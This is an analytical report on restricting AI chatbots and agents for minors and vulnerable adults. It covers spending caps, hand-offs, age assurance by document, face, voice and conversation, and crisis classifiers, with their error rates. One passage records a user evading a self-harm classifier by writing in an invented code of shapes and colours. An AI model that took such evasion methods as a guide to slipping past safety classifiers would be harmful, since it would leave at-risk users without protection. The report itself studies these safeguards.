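Parents had a simpler option in Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI has since retired. They could turn off its whole agent mode, which clicked and navigated for the user (Tom's Guide, *You can control what your kids see in ChatGPT*).

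When Google launched Gemini Agent in November 2025, it offered the feature only to adults in the US who subscribed to its most expensive plan. It has since added agent features to its Chrome browser, and eligibility rules may vary by feature.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main feature, by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Minors kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with the characters. For teenagers who used the service only to chat, the change was nearly equivalent to a ban.

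### Spending caps and a second approval

Some spending limits already apply to all users. Global News reported in June 2026 that Visa has promised spending limits and mandatory approval for payments that agents make in ChatGPT. In the US, Plus and Pro subscribers approve purchases by Dots agents through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

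In both cases, the person who approves the purchase is the person who wanted it, so approval catches the agent's mistakes but not the user's own. The approval step may also be temporary. Visa's Jack Forestell expects most purchases to need approval at first, but he told Ortutay and Sweet (2026) to imagine approving a thousand of them before the agent offers to stop checking. Most people would probably accept. A provider could withhold that offer from users at greater risk, which would be a very light targeted restriction because everyone starts with the same check.

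In a stricter version, the agent prepares the payment, and the payment system holds it until a second person confirms on their own device. Apple's Ask to Buy has worked this way for children's app purchases since 2014. OpenAI's parental controls include nothing similar for ChatGPT.

A spending cap works best when the bank or card company enforces it, because it then holds even if the agent misreads an instruction or the user persuades it to make an exception. The cap also has to limit total spending over a period, such as a month. With only a £50 limit per purchase, an agent can spend £490 on ten items at £49 each. A prepaid card with £40 on it is a crude but effective cap.

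### Handing the user to a human

In a hand-off, the AI system stops dealing with the matter and passes the user to a person. Most chatbots only recommend a helpline and leave the user to make the call. A hand-off needs staff available at that moment and a way to tell them what has happened, so that the user doesn't have to start again.

The practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed broadly wanted chatbots to connect children to human support, but they pointed out that referrals can easily fail. A child who doesn't realise that her relationship is abusive won't ring a number labelled as a sexual assault line, because she doesn't think it is for her. Telling children that school staff must report abuse is accurate, but it may frighten them out of speaking to anyone. Several practitioners wanted chatbots to suggest nearby services, while others worried about children revealing where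 they live. To avoid asking for personal details, one suggested listing what is available at each age and letting the child find the right line.

If an agent hands over to a human after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, someone has to decide whether to finish booking the trip or cancel it. The human needs a record of what the agent has done as well as the conversation.

### Exclusion

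Exclusion is the simplest restriction to describe. Meta excludes users below a minimum age from Muse, and Anthropic sets the same minimum for its Claude app. Anthropic's limit applies mainly to the app, because in 2024 the company began allowing other companies to build products for minors on the underlying model if they added safeguards. A 14-year-old may therefore use Claude through a tutoring service without being allowed an account of her own.

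Companies disagree about whether to exclude teenagers or build them a safer version. Jonas argued that teenagers will use AI either way, so it should be safe by default. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, takes the opposite view of AI companions, which he says are designed to create emotional dependency and aren't safe for children. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Steyer was objecting to products built around a relationship, and OpenAI's rules for teenagers are meant to keep ChatGPT from becoming one. Agents are a harder case, because a teenager may want one for homework and errands, and the main danger comes from the actions it takes.

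An age limit also applies only to the account holder, so a six-year-old without an account can still talk to a cuddly AI device on her mother's desk and be recorded by it. Campaigners told TechRadar (*Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, 2026) that Meta's Muse poses serious risks to children despite its 18+ label, because it looks like a toy and has always-on microphones. Meta also plans a keychain version, Muse Charm, that resembles a Tamagotchi.

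### What ends at 18

OpenAI removes nearly all of its teenage restrictions at once when a user turns 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, it warns the user about a week before the change, reminds them on or shortly before the day, and notifies a linked parent. It then turns off the teenage protections and ends the link to the parent, the alerts and the quiet hours.

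A user who has just turned 18 can restore some of these protections. They can turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, though it doesn't bring back every protection. They can also accept a new invitation from a parent or name a Trusted Contact. But the user has to take each of these steps, and someone who is severely depressed when she turns 18 may not. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking, in the notice it already sends, whether the user wants the same parent to become their Trusted Contact. The decision would remain with the adult, and if they agreed, someone would still be looking out for them.

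### An example: paying bills with early dementia

Suppose a 74-year-old retired teacher has early Alzheimer's disease. She knows what she wants and can explain why, but she sometimes pays a bill twice, and last month she paid £180 to a company that had sent her something that only looked like an invoice. Her agent can read her email and pay bills from her bank account. Something similar already exists. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal.

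The mildest option is a notice before each payment, in which the agent tells her, for example, that she paid this company £62 on Tuesday. This takes away none of her independence and would prevent most double payments. It wouldn't have stopped the false invoice, because she had never paid that company before.

The provider could also change the agent's behaviour so that it asks one question at a time, compares each new bill with last year's and says plainly when something looks odd. She might find this slow or a little patronising, but she would still make every decision. The weakness is that a well-written scam could fool the model too.

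A time limit would hold any payment to a new company for 24 hours. The user could no longer pay a new plumber on the spot through the agent. In return, she could reconsider the payment the next day, when she may be thinking more clearly or no longer be on the phone with a caller who was hurrying her.

With an alert, the teacher's daughter gets a message whenever the agent pays someone new. The teacher still decides, but she loses some privacy, because her daughter may learn about a donation or a present that was none of her business. The message could give only the amount, much as OpenAI's alerts to parents leave out the transcript.

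Removing the payment tool could be worse for her than several of the stricter options. The agent could still sort her bills and remind her when they are due, but she would have to make the payments herself, which is exactly what she has trouble with. She would lose some of the independence the agent gave her, although the agent also put that independence at risk.

A cap would let her keep the tool. Say she has seven regular bills that come to £410 a month, and makes about two other payments. The agent could pay the seven bills automatically, up to a total of £450, and ask her daughter to approve anything else. Her daughter would then have a say in about two payments a month instead of nine. This still gives another person a veto over her money, and some payments, such as a plumber's bill, would have to wait when her daughter can't be reached. It also depends on her daughter being honest.

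A hand-off would send unusual payments to someone at her bank, who could ring her to discuss them. This would protect her from a dishonest relative and give her someone to ask questions, but she would have to wait and explain her affairs to a stranger each time. She would lose the most if she were excluded from the agent altogether, because she would go back to paper bills, or her daughter would take over all of them, years before that was necessary.

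A reasonable setup for her would pay the regular bills under the cap automatically, hold anything new for 24 hours, and alert a person she has chosen. She makes all the routine decisions in advance, and nobody has a veto. If she starts approving false invoices despite the hold, she and her daughter could require a second approval for new payees only. They should review the settings every few months, because her condition will change.

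They also have to decide whether she can remove these limits. If she can remove them immediately, a fraudster on the phone can talk her through it. If she can never remove them, she has given up control of her own money while she is still able to manage most of it. She would still make the decision under a delay of a few days, and the delay, with a notice to her daughter, would defeat most callers.

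## How does a system tell that a user is under age?

An age limit protects children only if the provider can tell which users are children. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band. Age verification checks the age against a document or another trusted record, whereas age prediction estimates it statistically from a face, a voice, account behaviour or conversation. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) points out that AI can often guess an age accurately but can't confirm a date of birth.

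When a system restricts minors, a false positive is an adult restricted by mistake, but engineers who test age checks often use the term for a minor who passes as an adult. A low false positive rate in a vendor's advertising therefore usually means that few minors get through, though many adults may still fail the check.

### Birthdates and documents

The simplest method is to ask users whether they are old enough. Anthropic has people confirm that they are at least 18 when they open a Claude account, according to the Claude Help Center's *Age assurance on Claude*. This collects almost no data and rarely inconveniences adults, but a minor can get past it by lying.

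A passport or driving licence gives an actual date of birth. A teenager could borrow a parent's, so Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, compares the photo on the document with a selfie. Document checks mainly fail for adults who have no accepted document or refuse to show one. ABC News reports that many people are uncomfortable giving their driving licence to a company like Meta or Google. Meta promises to delete IDs within 30 days.

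A document check also proves only the age of the person who took it. A daughter who picks up her father's tablet can use his verified account.

### Account behaviour

A provider can estimate users' ages from how they use their accounts instead of asking everyone for documents. Social media companies already do this. Instagram looks at posts about birthdays or school, who a user's friends are, and which posts the user lingers on. It also looks at login times, since someone who is always offline during school hours is probably of school age. YouTube uses watch histories.

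This method relies on a user's history, so it has little evidence about a new account. It can also misjudge the age of people whose habits resemble those of another age group. A teacher who spends her evenings on homework questions for 14-year-olds may look like one of her pupils, and a 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT to run a small business may look like an adult.

Agents could make the times of activity less informative about a user's age. If an agent works through the night on a standing instruction, the account is active while its owner sleeps. The provider would have to separate the user's activity from the agent's.

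### What happens when ChatGPT suspects a minor

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes the current process:

1. The system looks at signals linked to the account, such as the general topics the user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.
2. It predicts whether the user is under 18. It may do so even if the user gave an adult's date of birth, and the prediction can change later.
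3. If it predicts that the user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active.
4. A user who previously had the adult version gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age.
5. An adult who wants to reverse the decision goes to Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
6. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the selfie or the ID, which it deletes within 7 days.
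7. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

How OpenAI handles weak evidence affects the system's errors as much as the quality of the model does. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. This default catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

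Adults who don't want OpenAI to predict their age from their behaviour can verify it first, if their account has the option, but they have to give Persona a selfie or an ID. Once an account is verified, OpenAI no longer looks for signs that a child is using it, so a father's account would stay in adult mode even if his daughter used it on his tablet every afternoon.

### How the fallback changes the cost of an error

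Claude has no teen version. When Anthropic detects signs that a user may be under 18, it disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti, another age-checking company. The user can take a selfie for an age estimate, upload an ID, or share proof of age from Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result, and reinstates the account if the user passes. According to the Claude Help Center, Yoti deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked the user's age.

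Mistaking an adult for a teenager therefore has much worse consequences on Claude than on ChatGPT. On ChatGPT, the adult loses some sensitive content and some features, probably including any dot they had set up, but they can ignore the email and keep working on a spreadsheet. On Claude, they can't use the product at all until they pass the check, which could be a serious problem if they rely on it for work.

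Suppose that losing the account for a day is 20 times as bad for an adult as spending the day in a teen version. A provider that disables accounts could then wrongly flag only a twentieth as many adults as a provider that moves them to a teen version, if it is to do no more total harm to them. With the same detection system, it could make so few mistakes only by waiting for stronger evidence, and it would miss more minors while it waited.

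The fallback also affects minors the system correctly identifies. If ChatGPT identifies a 16-year-old as a minor, she can still use a version designed for teenagers. On Claude she would lose access, so she has more reason to hide her age and may move to a product with weaker safeguards.

A second check can restore access for adults whom the first check mistook for minors, but it can't catch minors whom the first check missed, because they are never asked to take it. It can also wrongly pass some minors whom the first check caught. Suppose the first check, an age prediction, misses 12% of 17-year-olds, and the other 88% all try a selfie check that wrongly passes 7% of them. About 18% of all the 17-year-olds would end up with adult access.

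### How often ChatGPT gets it wrong

The best-known error rate comes from The Wall Street Journal's March 2026 reporting. According to The Decoder's summary in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives about 12 million minors mistaken for adults each week.

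That total is only a rough guide. It applies the error rate to every minor, but OpenAI automatically protects teenagers who give their true age, so the number of unprotected minors may be lower. The 12% figure also describes the system in its early months, and OpenAI has since said it is working to improve accuracy. Neither its January announcement nor its current help page gives an error rate.

There is no comparable figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. Their complaints show that adults are misclassified, but not how often. Some objected less to the restrictions than to having to upload a selfie to remove them.

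Wrongly flagging even a small share of adults would affect many people. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and correctly flags 88% of the minors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of adults, it would restrict 9 million adults and 88 million minors. If it wrongly flagged 10% of adults, it would restrict 90 million adults, slightly more than the number of minors restricted.

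Meta has accepted more outside scrutiny of its social media platforms. According to ABC News, its settlement with US states sets specific goals for how many minors its systems may mistake for adults and requires regular outside audits. Similar figures for ChatGPT would resolve much of the uncertainty if they also covered adults mistaken for minors. Without that second measure, a company could meet its target by treating nearly everyone as a minor.

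The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI faced this problem with its "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic conversations. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it in October 2025 and said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out. In January 2026, the company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they thought minors would inevitably get around the protections.

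OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The age errors were one reason, but advisers also feared emotional dependence, and OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research, as The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

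### Estimating age from a face

An adult wrongly classified as under age can correct the error with a selfie, but that check may also be only a guess. Estimating age from a face requires a camera and a reasonably clear picture. The software compares patterns in the face with those it learned from photos of people of known age, and doesn't need to know who the person is.

The most detailed public tests come from NIST, the US standards institute. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; updated August 2025) reports tests of companies' age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. Yoti's newest algorithm in that update was off by 3.3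 years on average, rising to 4.3 years on the border photos. Officers took those photos with a webcam, often in poor light or at an angle, so they are probably closer to what a user would take at home.

NIST used stored photos and didn't test the finished products that companies sell. Those products may ask the user to move closer or try again, which could make the check more accurate. But NIST also didn't test disguises or make-up, which a determined 15-year-old might use.

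### Why a buffer trades one error for the other

An algorithm with an average error of about three years will estimate that some 17-year-olds are 18 or older, so a pass mark of 18 will let them through. A provider can reduce this problem by setting a higher pass mark, such as 25, and asking everyone below it for another form of proof. Shops do something similar when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol.

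The table shows the effect for two algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The columns for 18- and 20-year-olds give the share who fall below the pass mark and need another check.

| Algorithm and pass mark | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 18-year-olds who need another check | 20-year-olds who need another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 25 | 2.4% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
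| Idemia, 28 | 0.7% | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| Yoti, 25 | 6.7% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Yoti, 28 | 1.9% | 97.6% | 92.7% |

With either algorithm, about 70% fewer 17-year-olds pass when the pass mark is raised from 25 to 28. However, nearly all 18-year-olds and most 20-year-olds then need another check. Idemia's algorithm sends 13% of adults aged 18 to 71 to another check at a pass mark of 25 and 19% at 28, if each year of age is counted equally. The share would be higher for a product with many users in their early twenties.

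A better algorithm can pass fewer minors and reject fewer adults, but moving the pass mark reduces one error only by increasing the other. If the pass mark is set well above the legal age, young adults will usually fail the face check and have to show a document anyway. The face check works best for people in their forties, who are rarely mistaken for children.

Younger children are easier to exclude. At a pass mark of 25, Yoti's algorithm passed 1% of 14-year-olds, compared with 6.7% of 17-year-olds. An average for "minors" therefore depends heavily on what share of those tested were nearly 18.

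The algorithms are improving. In May 2026, the lowest error at a pass mark of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The best algorithm in August 2025 passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds. The two figures may not be directly comparable because Biometric Update doesn't give the ages its figure covers.

### Differences by sex and origin

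Average error rates hide large differences by sex and region of birth. At a pass mark of 25, Yoti's algorithm passed 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as adults, but only 2% of boys from the same region. Among those born in Eastern Europe, it passed 5% of girls and 0.6% of boys. Most algorithms passed more girls than boys, but there were exceptions, such as one from Neurotechnology that passed 76% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa and 39% of girls.

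Results can differ by region of birth even within one sex. An algorithm from Innovatrics passed 17% of girls born in East Africa but only 1.4% of those born in East Asia. NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity, and its East African group covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. Some groups were small, so differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance, but the gap between 17% and 1.4% is too large for that.

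When software overestimates the ages of one group, minors in that group get less protection and adults face fewer unnecessary checks. Underestimating a group's ages has the opposite effects. In the May 2026 results, an algorithm from Onfido wrongly challenged 12.8% of men but only 6.0% of women. A test that measured only how many minors were missed would not show this extra burden on men.

Demographic disparities and average errors both seem to be falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update. Its article *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported in February 2026 that a new algorithm had cut the lowest average error for South Asian women to 2.5 years. Because companies use different algorithms and the rankings vary by demographic group, a provider needs results for the version it uses.

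### Estimating age from a voice

Young children often talk to AI instead of typing, so their voices could reveal their age before they have built up an account history. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could judge age from speech. The researchers used recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to 11 and asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were.

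The models wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recording. GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest error rate, with clips of about 30 seconds, and the highest, when the researchers cut the same clips to 6 seconds. A product that checks age from a child's first sentence could therefore perform much worse than a test with long recordings would suggest.

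Repeated attempts make the problem worse. In recordings with background noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. But the researchers asked it about each child 27 times, and it made this error at least once for 68% of them. If a product lets users retry until they pass, the chance of eventually passing matters more than the error rate for each attempt.

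Some failures occurred because the software that sent recordings to Gemini scrambled them. The model still gave confident answers. It estimated that one 7-year-old was 48, and it described small children as having the resonant voices of mature adults. Nothing in the output indicated a fault. After the researchers fixed the software, the model estimated that the same child was 7.

OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview during the study. The new model, gpt-audio, refused to say whether any of the children in one set of recordings was over 13. A provider has to decide how to treat such refusals. Stewart and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an error rate of 42.5% on the short clips when they counted only proper answers. The rate would fall to 14.7% if the provider took every refusal as a sign that the speaker was a child, and rise to 80.1% if it took every refusal as a sign that the speaker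 was an adult.

When the researchers counted a child as passing only if the model both estimated an age of at least 13 and answered yes to the over-13 question, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording. Retrying remained a weakness, since in one combination nearly a quarter of the children still passed at least once.

The study included no adults, so it didn't measure how many adults a voice check would restrict by mistake. It also tested general-purpose models, some of them now old, and earlier research suggests that software built specifically to classify children's speech can do better. But many voice products convert speech to text before the model receives it, and with transcripts alone, Gemini and GPT-4o each misclassified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13.

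### Inferring age from a conversation

A service with no camera, voice or account history may have to judge a user's age from the text of the conversation alone. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case. It first decides whether the speaker's age is relevant to the task. It then collects clues such as exams, parental rules, work shifts and rent, and checks whether each one is about the speaker, since a mother may ask about her son's exam. Finally, it weighs any conflicting clues and must support its answer with words from the conversation.

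The researchers created 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese and tested the system on 1,665 of them, half with minors and half with adults. None of the test conversations stated the speaker's age or school stage directly. Of the people the system flagged, 93.6% were minors (its precision), and it found 90.4% of the minors (its recall). The same AI model without the extra steps had a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 88.2%, so the extra steps mainly reduced the number of adults flagged by mistake.

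The system's precision would be lower on a service with fewer minors. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. If 10% of users were minors, as in the ChatGPT example, about 38% of the people it flagged would be adults. The real figure might be lower, because the researchers chose adults who were easy to confuse with teenagers, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams.

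They also gave 40 of the test conversations to 50 adults without special training, who were right 72.6% of the time on average. The system's 92.1% accuracy on the full test doesn't show that it is better than people, because the 40 conversations were harder. On the borderline cases, the adults were right only 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. Some conversations may not contain enough information to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

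When the evidence is insufficient, the system doesn't flag the speaker as a minor. OpenAI's policy is instead to default to the safer experience when in doubt. Even with the same detection model, the choice between these rules could greatly change how many minors are missed and how many adults are treated as minors.

The test used invented conversations in one language, so performance with real users is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the result alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and recommend human review of uncertain cases and a way to appeal. By that standard, a system could reasonably use a guess from conversation to move someone into a teen version that they can leave with a quick check, but not to disable the account of someone whose agent is halfway through booking a trip.

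## How does a system identify vulnerable adults?

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can correct the error with a passport, but one it mistakes for someone in crisis can't do the same, because no document proves that a person is or isn't vulnerable. Vulnerability can also come and go within weeks, and signs of it are often health information, which reveals more about a person than a date of birth does.

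A provider has four ways to learn that an adult is vulnerable. The user may say so, someone else may report it, a company may infer it from payments or speech, or software may look for signs of it in conversations.

### When the user says so

Users know things that software can't detect, such as a diagnosis or a recent bereavement, and a provider can let them act on that knowledge without disclosing it. Adults can turn on a setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*. Someone recovering from an eating disorder can use it without telling OpenAI about the disorder. Because the setting is also on by default for teenagers, having it on reveals little about a particular user's health.

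An opt-in setting only helps people who recognise that they have a problem. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and see no reason to change a setting. Other people know they are struggling but keep quiet out of shame or fear of losing a service, as many bank customers do. An adult can also turn the setting off at any time, unlike a true self-exclusion.

### When someone else reports it

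A daughter may notice that her father thinks a chatbot has chosen him for a mission long before he would tell a doctor. Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns reported by users or referred by third parties, and it considers how specific and imminent any risk of suicide is.

When someone reports that a user is vulnerable, the provider can't easily tell whether the report is honest. An abusive husband could report his wife as unstable to cut off the agent she is using to look for a flat. A doctor's letter would be harder to fake, but the patient may not have agreed to it, and the provider would then hold part of her medical record.

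Users could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who may report a concern. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user can name a Trusted Contact, who must accept within a week and can then receive warnings from OpenAI. A provider could also let that person report concerns to it.

### Payments and speech

A company that handles someone's money may notice signs of difficulty before the customer mentions it. Missed rent, a new payday loan and a run of gambling deposits at 3 a.m. together suggest a customer in difficulty. But each sign can also have an innocent explanation, such as an expired card or an account shared by two people. Slurred speech on a phone call could come from a stroke, alcohol, a lifelong disability or a bad line.

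Agents could make it harder for banks to identify vulnerable customers from their payments. If an agent pays the rent on time every month, a customer who has stopped opening her post no longer misses payments, and her bank loses an early warning. The agent's provider may have better evidence, because the agent can read her email as well as her bank statements. But to use that evidence, the provider would have to monitor much more of her life than the bank did.

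### Looking for a crisis in the conversation

The most developed method is a classifier, software that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes one that runs on Claude.ai and detects possible suicidal thoughts. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the banner may also offer a digital safety plan, a short plan that the user writes for getting through such moments. The classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide too. A novelist can ignore a banner, but she would have good reason to complain if the same flag removed her agent's tools.

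Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the test. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company. The test used 1,800 simulated messages, half describing a crisis and half about routine matters such as appointments and insurance. The filter caught 99% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, it caught 98% of the crisis messages but wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Nearly all of the researchers work for Verily and own shares in it.

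The same study tested a general moderation tool from OpenAI. On Verily's messages, it missed 58% of the crises and wrongly flagged one of the 900 routine messages. On the outside dataset, it missed 12% and wrongly flagged about 10%. A single accuracy figure from a company's own test is therefore weak evidence of how its filter will perform elsewhere.

About 91% of Verily's crisis messages were explicit about the danger, but real people are often less direct. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four AI models on conversations with people caring for a relative. On average, the models detected 37% of explicit statements such as "I want to die", but only 14% of indirect signs such as stockpiling pills. Those models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better at both.

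Better evidence comes from real users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how software had rated them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. An AI judge that the researchers used for their audit had flagged all six, along with five that contained neither. Those five were less than 1% of the other conversations but nearly half of the judge's flags. Because there were only six real cases, the share it would catch in the long run could be as low as 54%.

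When the researchers ran the judge on 20,000 conversations, it flagged 80 cases that Ash's built-in classifier had missed and that clinicians confirmed were real. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier found only about 85% of the real cases the judge flagged. Ash itself still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, so users were usually offered help even when the classifier missed their case. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

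One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages.

### Long conversations

Some signs of vulnerability appear late in a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well AI models could judge suicide risk in Chinese group chats from only part of the conversation. The models could recognise harmless chats from the first 30%, but they did poorly on suicide attempts, the most urgent cases, until they had seen most of the conversation. A system that checks only the opening messages would therefore miss many of the people in most urgent need of help.

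Developers have also had trouble keeping safeguards working over time. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). That October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations. That figure is hard to interpret without a starting point, since it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

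Anthropic's results from late 2025 show a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but did so in only 86% of longer scenarios. The longer scenarios tested more skills, so length may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic reported that two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were in some respects worse than earlier models at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the instructions Claude receives on claude.ai.

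These company figures all measure how well the model replied. They don't measure how often a detector misses someone in crisis or flags someone who isn't, and those error rates are what matter for a targeted restriction.

### Delusion and dependence

Delusions are harder to detect than explicit suicidal statements because people disagree about what counts as one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared an AI model's judgments of whether each message endorsed a delusion with the majority view of three human raters. The model found 80% of the users' delusional messages, but a third of its flags were wrong. The human raters agreed only moderately (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

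A detector can also work better on some kinds of text than on others. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on Reddit posts, and 94% of its flags were correct in a test on similar posts. In a further check, its overall accuracy was 76%.

Emotional dependence is hard to identify because users rarely show alarming signs of it, and the more common signs are mild. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for 14 behaviours linked to relying too heavily on an AI in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. The most common were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which many people would consider normal use of a companion app.

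Nguyen and colleagues found signs of actual harm, such as distress or loss of confidence, in 12 conversations. A system that flagged every conversation with at least one of the 14 behaviours would have flagged 72, at least five out of six of which showed no visible harm. They therefore recommend responding to patterns that recur and build on each other rather than to single signs.

AI models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. They never detected compulsively returning to the AI, which occurred once in the test, or feeling no need to talk to other people, which occurred five times. These two are probably among the most worrying signs on the list, but there were too few examples to tell much about whether a model could learn to spot them. The test also included one example of a behaviour for every four messages without it. The behaviours would be rarer in real use, so a larger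 share of the flags would be wrong.

Researchers also define dependence differently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instructs its classifier to count deeply personal disclosures as attachment only if the user also shows emotional dependence on the AI or describes a relationship with it. A man who tells a chatbot about his divorce could therefore show a sign of overreliance under another study's definition but not under this one.

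### When the condition is rare

Suppose 0.1% of users are in a dangerous state in a given week, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 1,000 are in that state, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only about 1 in 12 of the 10,890 people it flags are in the dangerous state.

The table applies the same calculation to error rates from Nelson et al. and Stamatis et al. The last two columns show what share of flags would be correct if 1% or 0.1% of the messages or conversations were real cases.

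| Detector and test | Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags at 1% | Correct flags at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 48% | 8% |
| Verily's filter, its own messages | 99% | 0.8% | 56% | 11% |
| Verily's filter, outside messages | 98% | 14% | 7% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, Verily's messages | 42% | 0.1% | 79% | 27% |
| AI judge, Ash conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 55% | 11% |

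OpenAI's tool has the highest share of correct flags because it flags very little, but it misses more than half of the crises. Its false alarm rate is based on a single mistake, so the figures in that row are especially uncertain.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to act without human oversight. Human review works at a small scale, but it would be very expensive for every user of a large service. With the detector in the example, a service with a billion weekly users would have to review about 11 million people each week. At five minutes per person, that would take roughly 23,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's human review for Trusted Contact is more manageable partly because it covers only adults who have signed up.

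### Flagging a message is different from labelling a person

A classifier usually judges one message or conversation, while a restriction applies to a person. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Errors add up in the same way. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and a user sends 200 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a week is about 18%. If the provider acts only after two flags, the chance falls to under 2%. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because someone writing a crime novel would set off the classifier again and again. A provider that waits for repeated flags will have fewer false positives, but those that remain will mostly affect people who regularly write the kind of harmless message the classifier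 gets wrong.

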